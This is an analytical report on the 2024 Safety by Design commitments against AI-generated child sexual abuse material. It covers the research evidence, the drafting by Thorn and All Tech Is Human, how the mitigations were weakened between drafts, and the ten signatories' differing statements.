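# The 2024 Safety by Design child-safety commitments for generative AI: how Thorn and All Tech Is Human drafted and launched them

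## The evidence in 2023 and early 2024 that AI was being used to make child abuse images

On 23 April 2024, ten technology companies publicly committed to principles meant to stop people using generative AI (software that produces text, images or video on request) for the sexual abuse of children. Two nonprofits led the effort: Thorn, which builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology development. According to the New York news channel NY1, the companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The principles come from Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a paper the nonprofits published with the announcement. The case for the principles relies on about a year of research into how offenders were already using the technology.

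In the paper, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means an image or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor, and it need not show the child taking part in a sexual act. AI-generated CSAM, which Thorn abbreviates to AIG-CSAM, is CSAM made wholly or partly with generative AI, so it includes both pictures of children who do not exist and photographs of real children with generated parts added. Child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) is the paper's shorthand for related content: images, video or audio that sexualise children, grooming and extortion messages, advertisements and requests for CSAM, and text promoting sexual interest in children. Safety by Design means building safeguards into a product from the start instead of adding them after harm occurs. The paper takes this idea from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The National Center for Missing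 and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US clearing house for suspected abuse material, and its CyberTipline receives companies' reports.

### Offender forums

Researchers first noticed AI-made child sexual abuse material (CSAM) where offenders trade images. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024), a legal analysis from the Stanford Internet Observatory, dates the first detections of highly realistic AI-made CSAM to early 2023. But Thorn had seen the images become more common every month since autumn 2022, according to a June 2023 Washington Post investigation summarised in OODA Loop's *AI-generated child sex images spawn new nightmare for the web*.

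On 24 June 2023 the Observatory and Thorn published a joint study, *Generative ML and CSAM*. Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) found that less than 1 per cent of the material in the online CSAM-sharing forums they examined was both computer-generated and realistic enough to pass for a photograph. Most of the computer-generated material came from the Stable Diffusion family of image generators, which anyone could download and run privately. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn, one of the study's authors, later convened the working group behind the commitments, and Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, became a signatory.

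The figure of 1 per cent is an upper limit for one category. It leaves out images that were recognisably artificial, and it describes the forums at a single early moment. Thiel and colleagues forecast that content indistinguishable from photographs would be common "in the very near future". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) reviewed seven studies, each on a different misuse of openly released models, and gave only the Stanford and Thorn study full marks on all six of its criteria. One criterion was whether a study gave evidence of marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add to what people could already do without them.

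The second forum study came from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and has it removed. The IWF started recording AI-generated material in May 2023 and ran a five-week study of the threat, which it described in *Prime Minister must act on threat of AI*. Its main report, *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), followed in October. IWF analysts counted 20,254 AI-generated images that users had posted in one month to a single forum on the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only with special browsers. They picked out 11,108 of these as potentially criminal. Twelve analysts then spent a total of 87.5 hours on those images, according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*, or under half a minute per image.

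Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) judged 2,978 images to be illegal under British law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs, and the other 416 fell under a separate statute on prohibited non-photographic images. The IWF warned in *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023) that even trained analysts would find it hard to tell the most convincing images from real photographs.

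The illegal images were 27 per cent of those the analysts assessed, and about 15 per cent of all the AI images on the forum. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a later review of the harms by Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), mistakenly applies the 27 per cent to all 20,000 images, which nearly doubles the implied number of illegal images. The count covers only one forum in one month, so it is not evidence of growth or of how common the material was elsewhere.

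In their ordinary work of assessing reports, IWF analysts acted on 51 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2023, 42 of them containing realistic imagery, according to the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. This figure is compatible with the 2,978 images because one report can cover many images. Together, the two figures suggest that the material was still concentrated where ordinary internet users would not come across it.

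### The training data

There was also evidence of abuse material in the data used to train image generators. Developers had trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion image links, each paired with a caption. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the collection for abuse material and published the results in December 2023 as *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The search flagged more than 3,200 entries as suspected CSAM, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS, *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*. Outside checks confirmed roughly 1,000 of them, which Thiel discussed in a Tech Policy Press interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

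Thiel had pursued the subject after a tip. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, an AI researcher, Alex Champandard, had found a dataset entry whose caption appeared to describe child exploitation. Champandard also noticed that someone had reported a similar problem in August 2022 to Hugging Face, the company hosting the dataset. In March 2023, an engineer who had worked on LAION-5B replied that the link was dead and that the team had removed it anyway. LAION temporarily took its datasets offline after Thiel's audit.

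The confirmed entries make up about one in five million of the collection. That proportion is a poor measure of harm, because each entry points to the abuse of a real child and companies had used the collection without removing these entries. The audit covered only the training data, so it cannot show how much these images contributed to what the models later produced. A model may also be able to produce abuse images without having trained on any, by combining what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. Thorn and its co-authors therefore recommend that developers keep those two kinds of content apart as well as removing CSAM.

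### Reports to the authorities

Reports to NCMEC contained over 88 million files of CSAM and other material related to child sexual exploitation in 2022, and over 100 million in 2023. These totals are the largest numbers in the paper, and they have little to do with AI. Thorn and its co-authors cite them to show that the system for protecting children was "already overtaxed" before generative AI added to its work.

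In NCMEC's first count of AI-related reports, 4,700 of about 36 million reports in 2023, or roughly one in 7,700, involved AI-generated material, according to *Generative AI*, a study from a United Nations research institute. The true number was probably higher, since a report counts as AI-related only if somebody recognises and labels it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that some platforms label AI material only when they are confident, or when their own service produced it, and that others may not label it at all. A reviewer may have good reason to be cautious, because wrongly marking a photograph as artificial could delay help for a child in danger.

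On 22 April 2024, the day before the companies' announcement, the Stanford Internet Observatory released a study of the CyberTipline. The researchers had interviewed people at technology platforms, at NCMEC and in law enforcement. They described a small staff struggling with the volume of reports, and tips that often arrived incomplete or full of errors. They warned that a flood of AI-generated material could overwhelm the system. This was a forecast, not a measurement of AI images arriving there. Some coverage described the flood as already happening, including NCJA's *Tip Line Overwhelmed by AI-Generated Child Abuse Material*, a summary for criminal-justice officials. NY1 reported that it "threatens to overwhelm" the tip line.

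### Individual cases

Forum studies and report totals reveal little about the children in the pictures, so the paper relies on police warnings and news stories for that information. On 5 June 2023 the FBI warned that criminals were turning ordinary photographs and videos from social media into explicit fakes and using them for extortion, and that the victims included minors. The warning did not include the number of cases.

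In August 2023 Australia's eSafety Commissioner warned that children were using AI-generated sexual images to bully their peers. In September BBC News reported that AI-generated naked images of local schoolgirls had circulated in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, and that more than twenty girls had come forward. In November the Wall Street Journal reported on fake nudes of students at a high school in New Jersey. In both places the suspected makers were boys the girls knew.

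These two news stories drew attention because they were unusual, but a survey gives some idea of how far the practice had spread. Thorn's *1 in 10 Minors Say Peers Have Used AI to Generate Nudes* (2024) reports that, of 1,040 Americans aged 9 to 17 surveyed in 2023, about one in ten knew of cases in which friends or classmates had used AI to make nude images of other children. This does not mean that one child in ten was a victim, since a whole year group can know of a single case. Thorn published the survey in August 2024, too late for the Safety by Design paper to include it.

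### Four routes to harm

Thorn and its co-authors concluded from this evidence that the misuse of generative AI hurts children in four ways, some better supported than others.

The first is that AI-generated images make it harder to identify victims. Investigators search through huge quantities of material for children who are in danger now, and every convincing fake is one more picture to rule out. Futurism's *Layers of Hell* repeats Portnoff's June 2023 description of the task as a needle-in-a-haystack problem, and the paper uses the same comparison. The study by Thiel and colleagues raises a related worry, that people who possess photographs of real abuse could claim the pictures are artificial. The IWF found that most of the illegal images could pass for photographs, which makes it plausible that fakes slow investigators down. But none of the studies recorded an investigation that AI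 images had delayed, or estimated the hours lost. One NCMEC report in 7,700 involved AI, so AI images had not yet added much to the material investigators had to search.

Much better evidence supports the second route, the creation of new victims and the re-victimisation of old ones. Both forum studies describe offenders adapting models to produce new images of children whose abuse was already on record. Pfefferkorn, weighing the same two studies in early 2024, wrote more cautiously of "some evidence" that this was happening. The school cases involved girls with no earlier history of abuse. The FBI had warned about extortion, but there was no count of cases. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a later analysis by Thorn and NCMEC of reports of financial sexual extortion. Among the reports that revealed the offender's tactics, 11 per cent involved threats with fabricated sexual images of the child.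 The harm along this route also does not depend on how viewers behave, because other people can see a recognisable child in the picture.

Third, the paper argues that the material increases demand for CSAM and makes society less sensitive to the sexualisation of children. Its only source for this is a letter in which American state attorneys general urged Congress to study the problem. The paper also says that research "indicates a link" between engaging with such material and contact offending, meaning the physical abuse of a child. For that it cites only *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders* (Christensen and Vickery, 2023), a qualitative analysis of newspaper coverage. Christensen and Vickery sorted press reports about offenders into themes, one of which was that offenders "didn't know" the material was illegal, and concluded that the reporting might help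 to educate the public. An analysis of press coverage cannot show whether viewing artificial images makes anyone more likely to abuse a child.

Stronger research exists, but its findings are mixed. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite population-level studies in which wider access to pornography, including CSAM, coincided with lower rates of sexual offending, though they warn that such natural experiments are hard to interpret. They also cite a 2022 study of CSAM users, in which people who viewed more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek direct contact with children. That correlation could arise because people already inclined towards contact also view more. Neither line of research dealt with AI-generated images. *Enhancing evidence based treatment of CSAM offenders* (2020), from the Australian Institute of Criminology, gives another reason for care. It reports that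 clinicians had long treated people who view CSAM using theories about "offline" sexual offenders, until research showed that the viewers had distinct characteristics.

The dispute matters most for pictures of children who do not exist, because the second route may not apply to them. Some philosophers have argued that such material need not be harmful if no real child is involved, and that it might prevent offences by serving as a substitute. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that real children are usually involved in some way, given what the LAION-5B audit found and how often offenders depict identifiable victims. They add that a substitute used privately and without limit has little in common with supervised harm reduction, such as a controlled supply of drugs. These are good objections to calling the material harmless, but they do not establish the link to contact offending. The review says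 that AI-generated CSAM "may" serve as a gateway, which is more cautious wording than the 2024 paper used, although Portnoff helped to write both.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography and rejected the government's claim that such images could lead indirectly to abuse. As Pfefferkorn explains, the state may not prohibit speech merely because it might encourage crime, though it can still prosecute obscene images and images of identifiable children. The ruling restrains legislatures, but a company deciding what its own model will produce can refuse on much weaker evidence. This is one reason voluntary commitments could go further than a statute.

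The fourth route is the spread of advice to abusers, for example on committing abuse or hiding evidence of it. This route has the least evidence behind it. The paper's only citation for it is the IWF report, which is about imagery. *Generative AI* records that chatbots had produced this kind of guidance, but nobody had published figures on how often it happened or how many offenders relied on it.

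### "Small, but growing"

The organisers' paper describes the prevalence of AI-generated CSAM as "small, but growing", citing the two forum studies, and Portnoff had told the Associated Press much the same in December 2023. The data support "small" well, since the forum study put photorealistic AI images below 1 per cent and NCMEC's figure was lower still. The evidence for "growing" was weaker in April 2024, because neither forum study published measurements over time and the claim relied on Thorn's own monitoring, whose underlying numbers were not public.

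Later counts confirmed this. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) records a 380 per cent rise in confirmed AI reports in 2024. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* shows that reports containing realistic imagery then rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025. *Position* (2026) puts NCMEC's count of AI-related reports at more than 440,000 in the first half of 2025. These totals depend partly on how hard people look and what they choose to label, so they are a poor measure of the exact rate.

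The point of Safety by Design was to act while the numbers were low, so the argument for urgency did not depend on prevalence. Thorn and its co-authors compared generative AI with the early internet, whose designers thought about hostile misuse from the beginning but did not widely discuss harm to children until the 1990s, by which time CSAM had spread far beyond the small postal networks that once contained it. Another reason to act early was that, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain, nobody can restrict how a person uses a model once they have downloaded it, and users can remove many of its safeguards. A developer can clean the training data and test the model before release, but it cannot control the downloaded copies, which was already the case for the early Stable Diffusion models in use on the forums.

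## How the working group formed and how its text changed

In July 2023, a month after Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory published their study of offender forums, Thorn and All Tech Is Human began bringing AI companies together to agree on safeguards. Their working group took nine months to produce a paper and a set of public commitments. The best evidence of how the group worked is an early version of the text that a US government agency put online, along with two panel discussions in which participants recalled how their companies came to agree. The panellists were promoting the result, so their accounts are more reliable on procedure than on how much anyone resisted.

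### The two organisers

Thorn, founded in 2012, builds software that helps technology companies find CSAM and investigators find victims. 404 Media's *Tech Companies Promise to Try to Do Something* describes it as the organisation of the actors Demi Moore and Ashton Kutcher. Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's vice-president of data science, said in the Forensic Focus interview *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff, Head of Data Science, Thorn* that she wrote her doctoral dissertation at Berkeley on using machine learning to protect children from sexual abuse.

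All Tech Is Human is a network for people who work or want to work on responsible technology, with more than 10,000 members by mid-2024. Its founder, David Polgar, wrote in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (2024) that Portnoff led the working group and that he was a member. At a July 2024 conference for trust and safety staff, who deal with abuse on technology platforms, Portnoff called choosing All Tech Is Human as a partner "a really easy decision", according to Thorn's transcript, *TrustCon 2024 Panel* (2024). She said this was partly because the network understood how far technology outpaces society's ability to consider its effects. She saw making companies accountable as one way to narrow that gap.

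The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported Thorn's work on generative AI, including Thorn's leading role in the working group. Thorn (2024) acknowledged the support in its press release of 23 April 2024 but did not give an amount.

Thorn also had an interest in what the paper recommended. Thorn and its co-authors list useful tools and services alongside their advice. For finding abuse material in training data, they list twelve, including Thorn's detection product, Safer. For red teaming, which means deliberately testing a model for harmful output, they list two, one of them Thorn's. They also refer companies to two Thorn datasets for checking models. Other authors benefit in the same way, since the list of twelve includes Amazon's image-recognition service and the outsourcing company Teleperformance. Thorn and its co-authors state that a listing is not an endorsement, and they include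 competing products, but a company that followed the advice could easily end up using a product from one of the organisations that wrote it.

### From the first meetings to publication

The organisers first thought of inviting the companies that build generative models. Early meetings convinced them that they also needed search engines and social media platforms, which spread synthetic images and the tools for making them, Portnoff recalled in the Pondering AI podcast interview *Generating Safety Not Abuse with Dr. Rebecca Portnoff*. They wanted both companies that release their models openly and companies that keep them closed.

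The only firm date between the start and the announcement comes from an unrelated government process. In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) asked the public for help carrying out a presidential order on AI and set a deadline of 2 February 2024. Portnoff (2024) emailed a comment on 1 February, copying in Polgar, and NIST lists it under that date.

That comment, Thorn's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, is the early version of the text. Each page carries the footer "Confidential — Do not distribute", but NIST published it with the other submissions. In it the organisers, seven months into their work, describe their paper as "nearing completion" and the companies' commitments as "currently being secured". The final paper cites a web page dated 16 April 2024, so they were still working on the wording a week before publication.

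In a February comment, the organisers wrote that the companies had come together to define and "endorse" a set of mitigations, their term for specific safety measures. In April the companies committed to nine much more general principles, and the mitigations appeared as recommendations for carrying them out. The companies may have retreated, or they may never have intended to promise every detailed measure, since the February comment mentions a separate set of commitments without giving their content. Emily Cashman Kirstein, who leads Google's public policy on child safety, said at the July panel that the working groups had held "granular conversations" and then generalised the results into principles. Portnoff told Pondering AI that the aim was for companies to commit to the principles and, "in some cases", to more detailed mitigations.

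### How the companies agreed

Two days after the announcement, Thorn hosted an online discussion with three of the signatories and published it as *A Safety by Design conversation* (2024). Ella Irwin of Stability AI said that reaching agreement inside the company "wasn't hard". Chelsea Carlson of OpenAI said the difficulty was in the practical details. Technical experts had to explain what was possible, what was possible but difficult, and what might work instead, until the group had something "doable by everybody involved". That requirement probably limited the text, because it favours measures that even the least prepared company can manage.

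Portnoff described two obstacles she had met repeatedly in a decade of work on AI and child safety. She said people at technology companies find the subject so horrific and complicated that they cannot look at it, and then decide not to try because no perfect solution exists. She was talking about past attempts to unite the industry, so her remarks are not evidence that any member of this group behaved that way.

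Of the participants, Google gave the most detailed account of its approval process. It develops models, offers them to users, hosts data, and runs both a social platform and a search engine, so it was one of the few participants with a product in every category the organisers had in mind. Kirstein, who had worked at Thorn before joining Google, told the July panel that a core group of staff went from one product area to the next to build consensus. They then took the principles to a series of leadership forums on child safety, children and families, and generative AI. To make this easier, they showed how the principles fitted into Google's existing AI principles. Kirstein had been at the company for almost three years and still discovered teams she had not known she needed to consult.

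According to Kirstein, nobody at Google needed convincing that the work was important, and the time was spent getting it in front of the right people. A company representative speaking publicly would be unlikely to say otherwise, but such an approval process is plausible for a company of Google's size and helps explain why the commitments were still incomplete in February. Kirstein also praised the principles for not being specific, because this left room for innovation, though it also makes commitments easier to approve and harder to check afterwards.

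Invoke, a much smaller company, signed in July 2024. Devon Hopkins, its representative on the panel, said that safety work could get plenty of support in meetings and still lose out when the company set its priorities, unless someone had written it into the business strategy.

### Writers and signatories

The paper lists seven companies as authors alongside the two nonprofits. Ten companies signed the principles in April 2024, including only four of those seven.

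| Company | Author of the paper | Signed in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Civitai, Metaphysic, Stability AI | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face, Inflection, Teleperformance | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | No, but thanked for its help | Yes |
| Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | No | Yes |

Teleperformance made a narrower promise than the signatories. It committed to support its clients in meeting the principles, according to a post that Thorn (2024) updated in July. Neither that post nor the press release explains why Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models, and Inflection, which builds its own, helped write the paper but did not sign.

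The organisers' documents describe Anthropic's role differently. In the press release, Thorn counts it among the companies that "outlined the principles" in the paper, but the paper only lists it among the experts thanked for "review and insights". Both could be accurate if Anthropic joined the discussions without drafting the final text. Kirstein thanked the Google staff who had sat in the working groups, so Google took part even though it is not listed as an author. The author list therefore shows who accepted public responsibility for the paper, but it is a poor guide to who influenced it.

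The preferred citation names fourteen people: four from Thorn, three from All Tech Is Human and seven from companies. Hugging Face is also an author, but the citation names no one from the company. The outside reviewers included Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the technology chief of the Internet Watch Foundation, and David Thiel of Stanford. Some of them had gathered evidence of the harms that the paper's measures address.

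### The nine principles and 23 mitigations

The principles cover three stages of a model's life, with three principles for each. While developing a model, companies should source their training data responsibly and keep CSAM and CSEM out of it, repeatedly test whether the model can produce such material, and make the origin of its output detectable. When releasing it, they should combat abusive content and behaviour in their products, host models responsibly, and encourage developers to take responsibility for child safety, for example by documenting the precautions they took. After release, they should keep abusive models and "nudifying" services off their platforms and out of search results, invest in research, and fight CSAM wherever their users might create or share it.

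Portnoff told Pondering AI that the group made the principles deliberately broad because companies were already building generative AI into so many kinds of product. Some of the promises are also weak. For example, the principle on marking images as artificial suggests "considering incorporating watermarking" where technically feasible, so a company could consider watermarking, decide against it, and still meet the principle.

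The 23 mitigations are more concrete. Seven concern development, seven deployment and nine maintenance. For each one, Thorn and its co-authors identify the kinds of organisation that should act, and whether it applies to open models, closed models or both. They also rate its expected impact and its scope:

- **Impact** is either "incremental", meaning a positive step, or "significant", meaning a game-changing intervention. Sixteen mitigations have the higher rating.
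- **Scope** runs from "narrow", for something one organisation can do alone, to "wide", for something that may need several to cooperate. Twelve are narrow and three are wide. The other eight fall in between or vary with the circumstances.

A company can start with measures that are significant and narrow, such as avoiding data sources with a known risk of containing CSAM, then work towards the less powerful or more complicated ones. The three wide measures are marking all generated images and video by default, assessing models before hosting them, and investing in tools that protect ordinary photographs from manipulation. The impact ratings are the drafters' own estimates, and they do little to help a small company choose where to begin because more than two-thirds of the list is rated as game-changing.

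Several mitigations depend on sorting image and video models by their capacity to produce AI-generated CSAM. Category 1 models cannot produce it, while Category 2 models can. Category 2 is divided into 2a, for models that produce it when a user explicitly asks, 2b, for those that may do so without such a request, and 2c, for those that someone has optimised to produce it. Platforms should never host a 2c model. They should either withhold a 2a or 2b model until its developer has added safeguards, or let people use it only on the platform, where filters can operate and nobody can download it. It is difficult in practice to establish that a model belongs in Category 1. Thorn warns that its test dataset can help show that a model belongs in Category 2 but cannot give assurance that it does not.

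The paper's 23 mitigations do not include independent checking. It lists transparency reports and third-party audits separately as "further opportunities", which the drafters considered too undeveloped, or too demanding for smaller organisations, to recommend for immediate action. The signatories did agree to publish progress updates.

Thorn has since used the framework in more formal projects. It led the creation of a working group at the standards body IEEE, which voted in September 2025 to send a draft to ballot, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design One Year of Progress*. Thorn (2025) also announced a safety protocol it wrote with the UK AI Security Institute.

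### Changes between February and April 2024

All 13 mitigations in the NIST comment reappear in the final paper. The drafters revised most of them lightly, but three of the revisions made the advice less demanding.

One change concerns the separation of children from adult sexual content in training data. Under the February text, developers of open and closed models were not to put images, video or audio of children into a dataset that contained adult sexual content. The April text covered only open-source models, whose developers had to make "best efforts" to keep the two apart. The February paragraph with the flat prohibition also had a "best efforts" sentence, so the standard for open models changed less than it may appear. The removal of closed models was the larger change. The flat ban on adult sexual content stayed in place for models designed to make people look younger.

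This separation matters because a model can combine concepts it learned separately, an ability researchers call compositional generalisation. Deleting CSAM from the training data is therefore not enough on its own.

There is a reasonable case for treating closed models differently, because their owners can check what users request and what the model produces, as the paper recommends. Nobody can impose such checks on a downloaded copy. But filters sometimes fail, and a closed model trained on both kinds of content may still have the underlying ability. The first principle also asks every signatory, including developers of closed models, to "address the risk" of having the two kinds of content together.

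Separation also limits legitimate uses. Hopkins told the July panel that Invoke and other open-source companies were considering removing children from the core training data altogether. This would make abuse images much harder to produce, but it would also prevent someone from using the model to illustrate a children's book. Hopkins added that no single person in an open-source coalition can settle that trade-off.

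The rule for assessing models before hosting them also changed. Under the February text, all providers, the platforms that host models, were to assess a model's potential to generate CSAM before making it available. The April text keeps that rule for first-party providers, which host only their own models. Third-party providers, which host models from outside developers, should assess them directly "where possible". Otherwise they can require the developer to complete a child safety section in the model card, a short document describing the model, and use the answers to decide whether to host it.

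The suggested section has nine questions, including what the training data contains and whether the developer has carried out red teaming. The answers give a platform information it might otherwise lack, and the questions make developers consider these issues before release. The section is still much weaker than a test, because a careless or dishonest developer can give false answers. The practical reason for the alternative is scale, since the drafters say elsewhere in the paper that third-party providers will need automated assessment in the long term to keep up with the speed at which people build new models.

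The third revision changed the standard for red teaming. If testers found a query that made a model produce abusive content, the February text required that the next version "no longer has the capabilities" to produce it from the same query. The April text requires the next version to be "less able" to do so. It may have been impossible to prove that a model met the February standard, since a model can respond differently to the same request each time. But any measurable improvement meets the April standard, even if the model still produces the material fairly often. Neither text sets a numerical limit on the failure rate, which would have avoided both problems.

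Other edits to the February version made it stricter. The April version added a request that developers who find abuse material in an existing dataset notify its maintainers. It also expanded the request that search engines remove links to services for "nudifying" pictures of children, so that it covers services that sexualise the pictures in other ways too.

The comparison has limits, because the organisers sent NIST only "some of the key mitigations". All 13 later received the higher impact rating, which suggests that the organisers chose the measures they considered most important. The ten missing measures may already have been in the full draft, so their absence doesn't show that they were added later. The organisers may also have shortened the items they did include. The model-card alternative, for example, could have existed in February and been left out of the summary. Shortening is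 a less likely explanation for the other two changes, where the drafters replaced one standard with another.

Neither text records who asked for the revisions, and the panellists did not discuss them. The model-card alternative suited Civitai and Hugging Face, which host outside developers' models and helped write the paper. Closed developers benefited from the narrower rule on training data. Neither fact shows that a company requested a change. All three changes could have come from technical experts working out what was feasible, as Carlson described, or from companies pressing for easier terms.

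## The announcement of 23 April 2024 and how it was reported

Thorn and All Tech Is Human announced the commitments on 23 April 2024, and several of the companies published their own statements alongside them. The wording of these statements varied more than the press coverage suggested. Because the principles are voluntary, each company's wording is the best guide to what it thought it had agreed to do.

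### The ten signatories

Four of the ten were among the world's largest technology companies. Amazon rented computing power and AI models to other businesses, Google and Microsoft ran search engines and chatbots as well as cloud services, and Meta owned Facebook and Instagram and released its Llama language models for anyone to download. OpenAI made ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Anthropic and the French start-up Mistral AI built language models. The other three worked mainly with images. Stability AI developed Stable Diffusion, Civitai ran a website where people shared image models, and Metaphysic used AI to create and alter faces for film.

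The same pledge therefore required very different amounts of work from different companies. Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) reports that its model, Claude, still produced only text a year later, so the promise to make generated images and video traceable hardly applied to the company. Stability AI had to apply the whole pledge to the type of model that offenders were already using.

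The current version of Thorn's press release on its website lists nine companies and omits Amazon. On the day of the announcement, Polgar listed ten for All Tech Is Human, with Amazon first. Amazon almost certainly signed. OpenAI (2024), Stability AI and Civitai all named it in their statements, as did Landi (2024) in *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI*, which the Independent timestamped 15:29 that day. Thorn (2024) included Amazon in a post three days later, and Amazon's CSAM report for 2025 dates its commitment to April 2024. Thorn's press release also credits "AWS Responsible AI", part of Amazon's cloud business, with helping to write the paper. None of these documents explains the omission.

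### The companies' own statements

Several of the statements share a template. Microsoft (2024), Stability AI and Civitai published the same sentence saying that the collective action "underscores the tech industry's approach to child safety", and OpenAI published a close variant. NY1 quoted the sentence as the words of Courtney Gregoire, Microsoft's chief digital safety officer. One part of the template, on how often the companies would report on their progress, varied between them.

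Meta wrote its own introduction to the principles. Google's post, *An update on our child safety efforts and commitments* (Jasper, 2024), was longer and mostly about the company's existing work.

| Company | What it published of the principles | Progress updates promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | All nine, in full | "Regularly" |
| Meta | All nine, in full, "to be applied as appropriate" | Yes, at no stated interval |
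| OpenAI | Eight shortened items | Every year |
| Jasper, for Google | None, but four measures of Google's own | None mentioned |
| Stability AI | None, but links to the text | Every year from 2025 |
| Civitai | None, but links to the text | Every three months |

Meta's qualifier may be harmless, because the principles cover developers, model hosts, social platforms and search engines together, and a company without a search engine cannot apply a rule about search results. But Meta also added a bracketed note to the principle on harmful tools, which commits companies to remove abusive models and "nudifying" services from their platforms and search results. The note limits this principle to search engines and public-facing hosts of other developers' models. Thorn's version has no such limit. On a plain reading, the note exempts Facebook and Instagram from this commitment, although people could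 use both to advertise such services. Meta did keep the separate commitment to fight abuse material itself on its platforms.

OpenAI's list differs from Thorn's text in three places. It has no item on hosting models responsibly. The principle on provenance, meaning information about where an image came from, becomes "Deploy solutions to address adversarial misuse", which doesn't mention provenance or watermarks. And where Thorn's text has companies remove harmful models and services, OpenAI promises to remove new AI-generated CSAM from its platform, which covers images but not the tools for making them. These differences may result from hasty summarising. OpenAI also says it has committed to the measures "as articulated in" the principles and links to the full text, so a critic could still hold the company to all nine.

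Jasper called Google's pledge a "voluntary commitment" and described four things the company was doing:

- removing abuse material from training data, by matching files against the digital fingerprints of known images and by using software that recognises new ones
- blocking requests that seek to exploit children
- testing its models for failures in text, images, video and audio
- taking reports from outside experts, whom it calls priority flaggers

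These are more concrete than the principles, and a reader could check some of them. But they cover only part of the text and include nothing on marking Google's output as artificial. Jasper didn't promise any progress reports either, though Thorn said in its press release that every participant had agreed to publish updates "as they act on" the principles. Thorn set no deadline or format, which is presumably why one company promised four reports a year and another an unspecified number.

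Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, a separate page on its website, describes its annual updates as transparency reports. In its CSAM report for 2023, Amazon summed up its commitment in one sentence, saying it would "safely design" its generative AI services to reduce the risk of people misusing them to exploit children.

The same Amazon report discloses that the company was giving Thorn, one of the organisers, free cloud services and technical support worth millions of dollars. Amazon had also helped to pay for a version of Safer, Thorn's detection product, that Amazon offered to its cloud customers. Its photo-storage service used Safer too. There is nothing improper about a large company supporting a child-protection charity, but Thorn would have been judging a donor and customer if it had tried to police the pledge.

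### Who was missing

In the paper, Thorn and its co-authors give examples of each kind of organisation they hoped would act. Comparing these with the signatories shows how much of the industry the pledge covered. Among the search engines named, the owners of Google and Bing signed, but those of Yahoo, Yandex and DuckDuckGo did not. Among the social platforms, the owners of Facebook, Instagram and YouTube signed, but those of Snapchat, Reddit, TikTok and X did not. The paper's examples of data hosts include LAION, which did not sign. Thiel had found abuse material in LAION's collection of image links four months earlier.

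Several well-known makers of image and video generators were absent too, including Midjourney, Adobe and Runway. So were the language-model developers Cohere and xAI.

Thorn did not publish a list of the companies it had approached, so the absent companies may have declined, missed the deadline or never received an invitation. Polgar wrote that the organisers would add more companies "over the coming weeks", but the next one, Invoke, did not join until July.

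Some of the missing companies made related promises elsewhere. In September 2024 the White House (2024) announced voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which includes abuse of adults. Adobe and Cohere, along with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised "feedback loops and iterative stress-testing strategies" in development, a phrase also used in Thorn's principle on testing. They also promised to remove nude images from training data, "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". That could go further than Thorn's text, which mainly concerns keeping adult sexual content away from pictures of children, though each company decides when removal is appropriate.

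Runway took a looser position. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, McDowell (2026) writes that the company's approach "closely aligns" with Thorn's principles, a statement that does not by itself commit the company to reporting.

### What the press reported

The Wall Street Journal interviewed Portnoff for the launch, and its reporter Deepa Seetharaman discussed the agreement in a podcast episode, *OpenAI, Meta and Google Agree to New Measures to Protect Children*. Other outlets drew on the newspaper's reporting. Engadget's *The world's leading AI companies pledge to protect the safety of children* quotes Portnoff telling the Journal that the project was meant to show that "you don't need to throw up your hands". Portnoff also told the newspaper that some companies, which Engadget does not name, had already agreed to separate material involving children from adult content in their training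 data. This was one of the few details about implementation to emerge at the launch.

The Independent and NY1 mostly repeated the press release. Landi quoted Portnoff's prepared statement almost in full and added a warning from the NSPCC, a British children's charity, that young people were already contacting its helpline about AI-generated abuse material. NY1 also mentioned the Stanford study of the CyberTipline. Neither outlet reported any criticism of the pledge.

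The coverage also focused on the best-known companies. Landi mentioned only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. NY1 named Stability AI and Civitai only in its last sentence, and Engadget didn't mention either. Landi's and Engadget's readers therefore didn't learn that Stability AI, which developed the image generator most common in the 2023 forum study, had also signed. Its signature probably mattered more for reducing abuse images than those of several of the famous companies.

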